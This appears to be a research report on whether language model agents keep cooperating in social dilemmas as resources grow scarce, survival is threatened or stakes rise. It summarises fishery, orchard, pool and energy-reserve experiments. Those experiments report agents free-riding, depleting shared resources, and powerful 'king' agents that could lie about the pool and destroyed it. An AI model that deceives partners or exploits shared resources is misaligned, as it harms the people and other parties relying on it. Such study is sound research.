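# Do Language Model Agents Keep Cooperating When Resources Run Short and Stakes Rise?

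## What does it mean for an agent's cooperation to survive scarcity and high stakes?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model agent calls such a model in a loop to observe a situation and choose actions in it, whereas a chatbot answering one question calls the model only once. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent by five operations that serve a goal: perceiving the environment, keeping track of its state, deciding, acting, and adjusting to feedback. In experiments on cooperation, the loop is usually simple. Software sends each agent a written account of the rules and all earlier rounds, reads a move from the reply, calculates what everyone earned, and adds the result to the account for the next round.

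People increasingly give language model agents tasks in which several parties shape one outcome. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) mention dividing budgets, using shared computing power and negotiating over common resources. Many of these settings are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly, or "defecting", but all lose if everyone does. Agents often cooperate in simple tests of this kind, and the question is whether they still do so when resources are scarce, when their own survival is at risk, or when large sums are at stake. This is hard to answer because some of these changes alter which choice serves an agent best, whatever its aims.

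### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the "sucker" payoff S. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S.

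Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, set T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. A player who defects gets 10 instead of 6 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 2 when they could have had 6 by cooperating.

In the public goods game, each member of a group either keeps a sum or pays it into a pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor and divided equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues use three players and a contribution of 10. With a factor of 2, each contribution grows to 20 and returns 6.67 to every player, so contributing leaves a player 3.33 worse off. If all three pay, each gains 10. A player who holds back while the other two pay gains 13.33. This dilemma between individual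 and group gain exists as long as the factor is larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or groundwater, is a stock that many can draw on, where what one takes is lost to the rest. Cooperating means holding back, but each user has an incentive to take more, since they keep all of any extra unit while everyone shares the damage to future growth. Garrett Hardin made this pattern famous as the tragedy of the commons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the cooperative choice is moderate use, not abstention, since nobody gains from an ungrazed pasture. It also notes that when a resource collapses at a definite threshold, an agent whose restraint would be just enough to save it does better by holding back, even on purely selfish grounds. An agent that overdraws at that point may therefore have miscounted rather than acted selfishly.

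### Shortage, danger and larger sums

A resource is scarce when the parties' combined demand exceeds what it can supply or replace. Suppose a fishery can replace 50 fish a round and five agents want 8 each. They want 40 in total, so all of them can take what they want without loss to anyone. If the yield drops to 30, the same demand exceeds it, and every fish caught beyond the thirtieth reduces the stock left to reproduce for later rounds. The ratio of demand to yield has risen from 0.8 to 1.33. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses control conditions with abundance, and with demand exactly equal to the threshold, to find where the boundary between abundance and scarcity lies.

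The dilemma in this fishery begins only at a ratio of 1. An agent that takes 8 fish in the good years has given up nothing, so its moderation in those years is poor evidence that it would accept a loss for the others' sake.

A threat to survival is distinct from scarcity. An agent can face removal when resources are plentiful, for instance if the operator switches off the lowest scorer after each round, and resources can run short without threatening any agent's survival. In a simulation, an agent that dies generally takes no further part and earns nothing more.

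Stakes are how much agents stand to gain or lose from the outcome, as distinct from how much of the resource there is. The same five agents fishing the same stock face higher stakes if a fish sells for $1,000 than if it sells for $1. Experimenters can change only the stakes by multiplying every payoff by the same number, as Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues did with the prisoner's dilemma.

### Which of these changes alter the incentives?

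In a single prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects under all three conditions, so the comparison requires a game in which such a player can gain by cooperating. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with no fixed last round, and each follows the strategy game theorists call "grim trigger", cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever.

Write δ for the weight a player puts on the next round, so that a point earned then counts as δ points now. The weight can reflect impatience or the chance that the next round never comes, and mathematically it makes little difference which. With the payoffs above, against a partner who plays grim trigger:

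- cooperating throughout is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ);
- defecting now is worth 10 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

Defecting gains 4 points once and loses 4 points in every later round. At a weight of 0.5, all the later rounds together count exactly as much as the present one.

Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the same threshold in different notation and shows that it assumes the cooperator is certain the partner will play grim trigger. If the partner is equally likely to always defect, the cooperator must also account for the sucker payoff, which is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector, and the required weight rises to 0.6. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium,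 meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Experimenters who want cooperation to be a rational option therefore end games at random, and *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses thresholds of this kind to choose the probability of stopping in games between language model agents.

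Multiplying all payoffs by 1,000 makes the threshold (10,000 − 6,000)/(10,000 − 2,000), which is still 0.5, so higher stakes alone do not change the incentive.

This holds only if the stated payoffs are everything the agent cares about and its choices don't depend on how the numbers are written, an assumption that Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Suppose an agent values keeping faith with its partner at a fixed 5 points. In a single round of the original game, defecting gains at most 4 points, so the agent cooperates. At a thousand times the scale, defecting against a cooperator gains 4,000 points, so the agent defects, though it values keeping faith as much as before. The claim also doesn't cover raising the temptation T alone, because that changes the game.

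A risk of dying lowers the weight on future rounds. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives this weight as (1 − p)/(1 + r), where p is the chance that the game ends after a round and r is the interest rate for one period. If two agents would have a weight of 0.6 without danger, and one of them faces a one-in-five chance of dying each round, that agent's weight falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and cooperation is no longer in its interest. A danger to the partner lowers the weight in the same way, since a dead partner can neither reward nor retaliate.

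Shortage can raise the threshold by reducing what two cooperators share, or lower it by making mutual defection more damaging. The table starts from a weight of 0.6 and shows each change separately.

| Change | Threshold | Effective weight | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| All payoffs × 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 15,000 | 13,000 |
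| Shortage cuts R from 6 to 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 13.75 | 13.0 |
| Shortage cuts P from 2 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| One-in-five risk of dying each round | 0.50 | 0.48 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

The size of a threat matters as well as its presence. For a pair whose weight would otherwise be 0.9, the risk of dying has to exceed 44 per cent a round before cooperation stops being the better choice. The calculation assumes that this risk is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. If defecting keeps an agent fed, the incentive to defect is stronger than the table shows.

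Danger gives agents a reason to cooperate when cooperating averts it. In the game that Huynh, Pham and colleagues study, six players hold 40 units each and lose all their remaining savings with some probability unless the group contributes 120. Meeting the target leaves an average of 20 units each, so the group does best by contributing when the risk is above one half. In theory, the usual link between longer life and more cooperation can also fail. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players choose which parts of their record to reveal, and other effects of a longer life outweigh the stronger incentive to cooperate.

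### Why less cooperation need not mean different aims

An agent's aims, as the term is used here, are what its choices consistently favour, which implies nothing about an inner life. In that sense, the agents in the first and last rows of the table have the same aims. A drop in cooperation under threat does not by itself show that an agent's disposition has changed.

*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) reaches a similar result using a mathematical model of human behaviour. In each round, agents choose to work alone, work with others, or exploit a cooperating group. Working alone returns exactly the resources put in, while working with others returns 1.2 times that amount if nobody cheats. Exploiting a group brings either a large gain or a penalty, and averages out at zero. All the agents want as many resources as possible and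 need to stay above a threshold, because falling below it is disastrous.

An agent well above that level does best to cooperate if others are trustworthy enough, but one near or below it does best to exploit, however trustworthy the others are. Only a successful theft can lift such an agent to safety in one step, and a penalty hardly worsens its already desperate position, so doubling the penalty makes little difference. Once about a tenth of the population exploits in the first round, trust falls, and agents with resources to spare withdraw to working alone. Cooperation then disappears from the whole population, even though no agent has changed its policy.

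An agent that exploits others whenever it is desperate may be consistent and still be a bad choice to manage a shared budget. But the remedy differs, because keeping such an agent out of desperate situations may help more than trying to retrain it.

### Observed cooperation and cooperative disposition

A cooperative disposition is a tendency to give something up for the benefit of others or the group, across situations. Consistency across situations is the most important part of this definition. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, look for this trait in people by checking whether those who cooperate in one game also cooperate in others, and again some months later. They use only games in which nobody can build a reputation, because a person who expects something in return has a selfish reason to be generous.

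Research on language models uses the phrase more loosely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) applies it to how often models cooperate over a set of games, which describes their behaviour under those conditions. *You Only Align Once* (2026) comes closer to the stricter sense. It contrasts a disposition with "behavioral compliance" and tests for the disposition by moving trained agents into a different environment and instructing them to exploit others.

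A cooperation rate from one setting can't show whether an agent's cooperation would survive scarcity and high stakes. This is especially true in self-play, where every agent is a copy of the same model. Huynh and colleagues point out in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that an agent that weighs the stakes and one that follows a fixed rule can make the same choices in self-play. If six copies each pay a sixth of the target, they may have judged the danger worth averting, or they may divide any target by six. Varying the danger can distinguish the two explanations, especially when paying can't raise the payer's own earnings, as when the risk is zero or the group has already met its target.

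### The hypothesis

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) examines whether agents' cooperation or defection changes when they move from abundance to survival conditions. This report considers a stronger hypothesis, that agents that cooperate in plenty and safety have only a weak or conditional disposition to cooperate, and that scarcity, threat or high stakes reveal this. A further claim is that training in conditions of plenty hides the behaviour from developers until a shortage occurs.

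A drop in cooperation is weak support on its own, since an agent with fixed aims may show one too. A drop larger than the incentives account for would be better support. An agent whose weight is 0.9 and who faces a one-in-ten risk of dying has an effective weight of 0.81, far above the threshold. On Andres's formula, it should keep cooperating unless it thinks there is less than about a 13 per cent chance that its partner is playing grim trigger. If it defects even though the chance it states is at least that high, changed incentives are a poor explanation. The case is stronger if the decline appears in several games and wordings, begins as the pressure rises, and is absent from a negative control, which leaves out the shortage or threat but keeps the rest of the scenario.

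The hypothesis would be weakened if cooperation held steady or rose under pressure, or if it fell only where, and only as far as, the payoffs made cooperation a losing choice. A fall of the same size in the control would suggest that the wording or length of the task was responsible. Evidence that the agents meant to preserve a resource but miscalculated would also count against the hypothesis, because an agent that cannot work out a sustainable catch will ruin a fishery even if it is willing to cooperate, and its error would go unnoticed while fish were plentiful.

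## How well do agents look after a shared resource?

The best-known test of this question is a simulated fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, in which five copies of one language model share a stock that regrows. Several later experiments use GovSim's rules or measures.

### How GovSim works

The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has the same steps:

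1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and all five catches leave the lake at once. If the agents ask for more than there is, the software shares out the fish at random, unit by unit.
2. A simulated mayor announces who caught what, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months. The agents know these rules of growth, earn $1,000 a ton, and aim to make as much as they can over many months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners share a river that their production pollutes.

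With a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Suppose one agent takes 20 while the others take 10. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, so the group must limit the next month's catch to 30, or 6 each, to refill the lake. The dilemma is that the agent that overfished lands 26 tons over the two months instead of 20, while each of the others lands 16 instead of 20 and the group lands 90 instead of 100. But even a selfish agent has good reason to avoid a collapse. If all five take 20, the lake is empty after a month and each agent finishes with 20 tons, instead of the 120 it would have caught by taking 10 a month for twelve months.

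### What the models of 2024 did

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. They defined the survival rate as the share of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months. Only five models made the resource last that long in any run.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
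| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other. Results also differed widely between scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo preserved the fishery every time but never preserved the pasture, although the arithmetic was the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only one quantity, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

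Removing discussion between agents increased overuse by 22 per cent among the four models with survival rates above 10 per cent. Agents that could talk usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. In a separate test where models chose a harvest alone, none picked a sustainable amount more than about 30 per cent of the time.

Another experiment drew on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The experimenters added one line to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource lasted four months longer on average. But that amount was the current sustainable limit, so the line gave agents the result of a calculation as well as a moral prompt, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The line also didn't help in every scenario. With it, all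 of Llama-3-70B's runs survived in the fishery and the river, where none had before, but the model still stripped the pasture in the first month.

Established cooperation was fairly easy to disrupt. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months, then added a fifth that was told to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, though, the newcomer took a large first catch and then cut back after the others objected.

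*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment on a smaller scale, with eight of the original models and three runs per condition. Without the extra line, each model passed or failed as it had before, and adding the line again helped several weaker models pass. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, survived every run and caught almost the maximum, which weakens the idea that only the largest American companies' models can manage a commons. Translating the instructions into Japanese made little difference.

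Curvo and colleagues also put different models in the same group. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake within a month when it played only with copies of itself. Beside four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but reduced its catch once they proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the fish stock survived in all three runs. With two GPT-4o mini agents in the group, the stock survived in one run of three, and with three of them the fish were gone after the first month. Persuasion worked only if enough fish were left when the agents began to talk.

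### One level of scarcity

These collapses don't show that scarcity makes agents less cooperative. Standard GovSim uses the same lake, growth rate and number of agents in every run, so the lake can never replace more than 50 tons a month. We can't tell from these runs whether agents that took 12 tons each would have taken a different amount from a lake that could replace 80. Fish do become scarce in a failing run, but the agents' earlier catches cause that shortage. Piatti and colleagues leave changes in the regrowth rate and sudden shocks to the stock to future work.

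A variation by Curvo and colleagues shows that agents' survival can change a lot even when scarcity stays the same. They replaced the fishery with a shared house that had the same mathematical structure, where rubbish piles up and agents must spend effort removing it before the house becomes unlivable. Of the eleven models that played both versions, three survived every fishery run and eight survived every rubbish run. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues connect the result with loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and suggest that the models may have absorbed customs about sharing household chores.

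### OpenSocialJax

GovSim's agents know the rules and talk every month. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, published in October 2026, removed the talking and hid some of the rules. Five agents move around a grid, see only what is near them, and play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. They keep notes between trials, so they can learn how the world works and what the others tend to do. Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies, on three different maps in each of two environments:

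- In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Agents score by eating apples and earn nothing for cleaning, and they must find out by trial which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste.
- In OpenHarvest, apples grow in six patches. An eaten apple grows back only while others hang nearby, and it does so faster if there are many of them. A patch that agents have eaten bare stays bare until the trial ends. The agents know this from the start, but not how many points each colour and stage of ripeness is worth.

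OpenCleanup is a public goods problem, and OpenHarvest is a common-pool resource. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both.

In OpenCleanup, nearly every team left the cleaning to fewer agents as the trials went on. Guo and colleagues measured this with an "effective number of cleaners", 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. The number is 5 when five agents clean equally and 2 when two agents split the work evenly. It can fall because a team divides its labour sensibly, so the total amount of cleaning matters too. Total cleaning and earnings both stayed high in teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and of the open models Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding. In one trial, a copy of GPT-6 Luna ate 39 apples without entering the river,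 while another copy cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing.

No team kept its orchard alive through a full trial of OpenHarvest. The GPT-6 models and the open models stripped theirs early each time and did not improve with practice. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard productive for much longer. Guo and colleagues conclude that stronger models delay the failure but do not prevent it.

The scores slightly overstate Claude's restraint, because only about half of its lead over GPT-6 Sol came from having more apples to eat. Claude agents averaged 13.5 points a trial, against 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the others. They also waited for the most valuable stage of ripeness more often, and earned 0.84 points per apple to GPT-6 Sol's 0.73. Dividing points per trial by points per apple gives roughly 16 apples per Claude agent and 14 per GPT-6 Sol agent.

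Claude's restraint also faded. After the first trial, one of its agents resolved never to take the last three apples in a patch. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial, but from the third onwards, in almost all their notes, the agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others, all copies of the same model, took the apples anyway. Every trial began with a full orchard, so a change in scarcity can't explain the decline, but the agents' growing record of what the others had done could. Each agent had also been told that only its own points counted. When Guo and colleagues gave copies of GPT-6 Luna either selfish or group-minded roles, the selfish ones earned more in OpenHarvest no matter how many of their companions cooperated.

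They then put five different models in one team, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the most cooperative member. In OpenCleanup, it kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude's agent earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, it soon stopped holding back ("Apples held back mostly go to others", one note reads), and the orchard died as early as it did for the weaker models. One agent's cleaning could benefit the whole team, but its restraint couldn't save apples that four others were free to eat. It also had no way to talk the others into eating less, whereas the DeepSeek-V3 agents at the lake had been able to use persuasion.

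### People under the same pressure

Poor results from agents would mean less if people did equally badly. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest, the game from which OpenHarvest derives. Six trees carry up to 64 apples, and a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. Each group shared the trees with a program that harvested without restraint. The software also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. Each apple had a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of being removed, unless it was the only one left on its tree.

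The researchers scored each group's resilience on four measures: apples remaining, trees remaining, equality, and how often each player got to eat. They compared these with a baseline from undisturbed games, so a score of 1 means the group did as well as the baseline. People scored higher than agents. As the shocks became more frequent and severe, people's scores stayed steady, while those of agents that could not communicate fell sharply. Communication helped the agents much more than it helped the people, but the agents still scored lower.

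Groups of people and groups of agents ate apples at similar rates, but people left more apples and trees behind. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people refrain from taking the last apples on a tree, while agents tend to take them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure it directly. It fits the results of a further experiment that lasted four times as long, with slower regrowth, in which people finished with about a quarter of the apples but about 60 per cent of the trees. Agents did not take part because their groups had already used up the resource in the shorter version.

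This study compares people with one old model, and it provides less evidence about scarcity than its design might suggest. Removing apples lowers two of the four measures whatever the players do, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean that agents became greedier. Every group also met the shocks in the same order, from mild to severe, which mixes the effect of severity with that of experience. Only people faced the slower regrowth, so the model's results are missing for the trial that matters most here.

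### Unequal power

All the agents described so far had equal rights to the resource. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power without changing the resource. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent that takes z dollars from the pool earns z/3 points plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in it. Taking $3 therefore earns an agent 1 point but reduces its share of the remainder by 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other agents loses 0.75.

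In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and can each take up to $30. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the final version, the king alone sees the size of the pool and can lie about it to the others. The agents cannot hold discussions in any version. The table gives survival rates for six of the eleven models, over five runs each.

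| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column shows how much a good result depends on the game. GPT-4o mini, which ruined GovSim's lake in a month, preserved this pool in every run without any discussion, possibly because Borah's agents earn something each round from what they leave behind and so give up less by taking less.

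Self-interest explains the other columns less well. Suppose the three subordinates take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 5 points from that and 15 from the remainder, and can earn those 20 points in each of twelve rounds, for a total of 240. Yet GPT-4o mini's kings took 96 per cent of the money available to them, and the pool rarely outlasted the first round. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this well either, because in separate tests the same model chose a sustainable amount every time, and all six models nearly always preferred a sustainable plan to an immediate grab. So once one agent had more power over the resource, agents that had cooperated as equals destroyed it against their own interests, even though it was no scarcer than before.

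### Norms when the payoffs are unknown

Borah's agents knew exactly what each choice would earn, but those in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) have to infer it from experience. Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing, consumes a fixed amount every round, and can pay to punish another agent. Agents also see how some of the others fared, and each round they propose and vote on a group rule written in ordinary language. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapses or any agent starves.

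In tests that removed parts of this system, voting did more to keep groups going than information about others' results. With neither, groups lasted 16 rounds on average. With information alone they lasted about 18, and with voting alone 27. Groups whose agents began with selfish principles, such as maximising the catch while fish were abundant, reached 38 rounds with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that seeing others' results can harm such groups, since agents may copy whoever is winning in the short term by overfishing. An explicit shared rule seems to help groups in some of the ways that discussion does in GovSim.

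Unlike GovSim, this simulation also varies how fast the resource grows. Each round, the remaining stock R grows by rR(1 − R/K), where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. Growth peaks at rK/4, when the lake is half full. When K is 100, that peak is 5 units in the "harsh" setting, where r is 0.2, and 15 in the "rich" one, where r is 0.6. The same demand therefore gives a demand-to-yield ratio three times as high in the harsh setting.

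In the harsh setting, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer if the agents began with altruistic principles, while groups of smaller models failed early whatever principles they began with. In the rich setting, the smaller models often did better when they began with selfish principles, because altruistic agents sometimes caught so little that one of them starved even though there were plenty of fish. DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds in the rich setting by raising its catch cautiously, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o kept to more conservative rules and usually failed around round 30.

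Survival time cannot show whether shortage made any of these agents less cooperative. A slow-growing stock runs out sooner even if every agent fishes exactly as it would in a richer lake, and a short run in the rich setting may mean that the agents took too little. Answering the question requires comparing how much agents choose to take when only the yield changes. The energy reserve experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* is closer to this design.

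## What happens when only the degree of scarcity changes?

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026), four copies of a model share a reserve of electricity. In the main comparison, the researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled and kept the agents' needs, instructions and options the same. Including two further checks, they ran 180 games of 24 rounds each.

### The shared energy reserve

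Each agent plays a "prosumer", a consumer of electricity who also produces some. By day it has 7.25 kWh to spare, and by night it needs 10 kWh, of which it can switch off up to 3. It also owns a battery that holds 10 kWh and starts with 2.5. Each round has four steps:

1. By day, each agent divides its surplus between its own battery and the shared reserve, which also refills from a renewable source.
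2. At night, each agent decides how much of its flexible demand to switch off, and its battery covers as much of the rest as it can.
3. The agent asks the reserve for what it still lacks. If the requests add up to more than the reserve holds, the software cuts them all by the same proportion.
4. The agent buys anything still missing from the public grid, at a high price.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. It regrows by the same formula as the fish in Gupta and colleagues' simulation, so it gains the most when it is half full: rK/4 per round, where r is the growth rate and K is the capacity. Heavy use and deep discharge wear the reserve out, slowly lowering K.

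The prompt gives each agent the goal of keeping its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. It includes a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily lowers its future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no instruction to cooperate or to protect the reserve. Agents can see how full the reserve is and how much energy should flow in that day. They cannot communicate or see what the others have taken, and they don't know how many rounds there will be.

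### How much restraint did the reserve need?

For this reserve, the demand-to-yield ratio takes this form:

ratio = total demand on the reserve ÷ (rK/4)

An agent that stores its whole surplus still lacks 10 − 7.25 = 2.75 kWh a night, so the group needs 11 kWh. The researchers set r to 0.917, 0.733, 0.667 or 0.611, which gives ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve can replace 9.17 kWh a round, which is 1.83 kWh less than the group needs. Divided among four agents, the shortfall is about 0.46 kWh each, less than 5 per cent of what an agent uses in a night. If each agent switched off that much, the reserve would stay at 30 kWh indefinitely, ignoring wear, and each agent would give up 11 kWh over the 24 rounds of the game. Once the reserve is empty, each agent has to switch off or buy 2.75 kWh every night, which adds up to the same 11 kWh in four nights.

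### What the agents did

The researchers measured depletion by the "reserve gap", which is how far the reserve closes below half its capacity, averaged over all rounds:

reserve gap = (1/T) × Σ max(0, S* − Sₜ)/S*

Here T is the number of rounds, Sₜ is the energy left at the end of round t, and S* is half of the current capacity. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a round below half, and would be 1 if it were empty at the end of every round. The table gives the average over ten runs.

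| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

The gap increased sharply at the threshold. For each model, it was larger in every run at 1.1 than in any run at 1.0. The prompt and the rules were the same on both sides of the threshold, so they cannot explain the depletion without the shortage.

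At a ratio of 1.2, the average reserve fell below half capacity between rounds 5 and 7, and agents emptied it almost completely in 29 of the 30 runs. In those runs it first ran out in round 14 on average with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT. GPT's requests over the first twelve rounds were only 4 per cent higher than the reserve's peak replacement. Such a small excess can empty the reserve because a low reserve refills more slowly. At 30 kWh it gains 9.17 kWh a round, at 10 kWh it gains about 5, and once empty it gains nothing unless agents contribute. Agents did not restore it in any run.

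The result also held when the refill was fast. In one check, the researchers set the refill rate r to 0.90, nearly as high as in the abundant condition, and raised demand to 16.2 kWh to keep the ratio at 1.2. The gaps were larger, at 0.63 for GPT and Gemini and 0.72 for Grok.

In another check, the models reasoned for longer. Gemini's gap at 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's stayed at 0.58. The changes for GPT and Grok could be due to chance, so longer reasoning clearly helped only Gemini.

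All these results come from one prompt and three models that are weaker than the best of late 2026. The agents played only with copies of themselves and had no way to agree on a limit, although discussion had helped agents in GovSim. The experiment is good evidence of where depletion begins under these rules, but not of how common it would be elsewhere.

### Did scarcity make the agents greedier?

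A group can drain a scarce reserve without changing its behaviour. For example, agents might follow the same rule in every condition, storing their whole surplus, switching nothing off, and asking the reserve for whatever they still lack. Putting this rule into the experiment's equations, including those for wear, gives a gap of zero at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, about 0.355 at 1.1, and 0.58 at 1.2.

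Those are almost exactly Grok's results. The rule also predicts that early requests at 1.2 average 1.11 times the peak replacement, and Grok's did. So Grok's agents probably took as much from the reserve in abundance as in scarcity, and this did harm only when the reserve could no longer replace what they took. GPT and Gemini had smaller gaps than the rule predicts, so their agents contributed or held back somewhat more than it requires, though not enough.

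Grok's agents did change their behavior once the reserve was empty. The group was then short by 11 kWh a night for about ten nights, roughly 110 kWh in all, but it bought only 28 kWh from the grid. The agents must have covered most of the difference by cutting their demand, which they were evidently able to do. They ended up cutting far more each night than the 0.46 kWh that would have saved the reserve.

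A model can also look generous because it habitually contributes the same amount. Huynh and colleagues studied a game in which six players contribute to a pool to avert a disaster. Four of five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could only reduce their own earnings. When asked, several models correctly identified which choice earned more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

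### Would selfish agents have drained the reserve?

The researchers computed two benchmarks to judge the models' play. Both use a score that deducts 1 point for each kWh bought from the grid and half a point for each kWh switched off. The score also gives later rounds a weight, γ, which works like δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents never saw either number.

The first benchmark, a "social planner", picks one policy for all four agents to get the best total score. It tests whether the group could have saved the reserve and benefited from doing so. In the second, "open access", each agent chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. The computer searches for a point where no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. The table shows the resulting reserve gaps.

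| Benchmark | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, γ = 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| Open access, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

Purely selfish agents preserve the reserve even at 1.2 if they are patient enough. Suppose three agents save nothing and the fourth covers the whole shortfall of 1.83 kWh by switching off part of its 3 kWh of flexible demand. It loses 0.92 points a night. If the reserve were empty, it would have to do without 2.75 kWh and would lose at least 1.38 points a night. An agent that gives later nights enough weight therefore gains by saving the reserve, even if nobody helps.

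Small differences in γ matter because the losses come late. A loss fourteen rounds away counts for about half as much as the same loss now when γ is 0.95, and less than a quarter as much when γ is 0.90.

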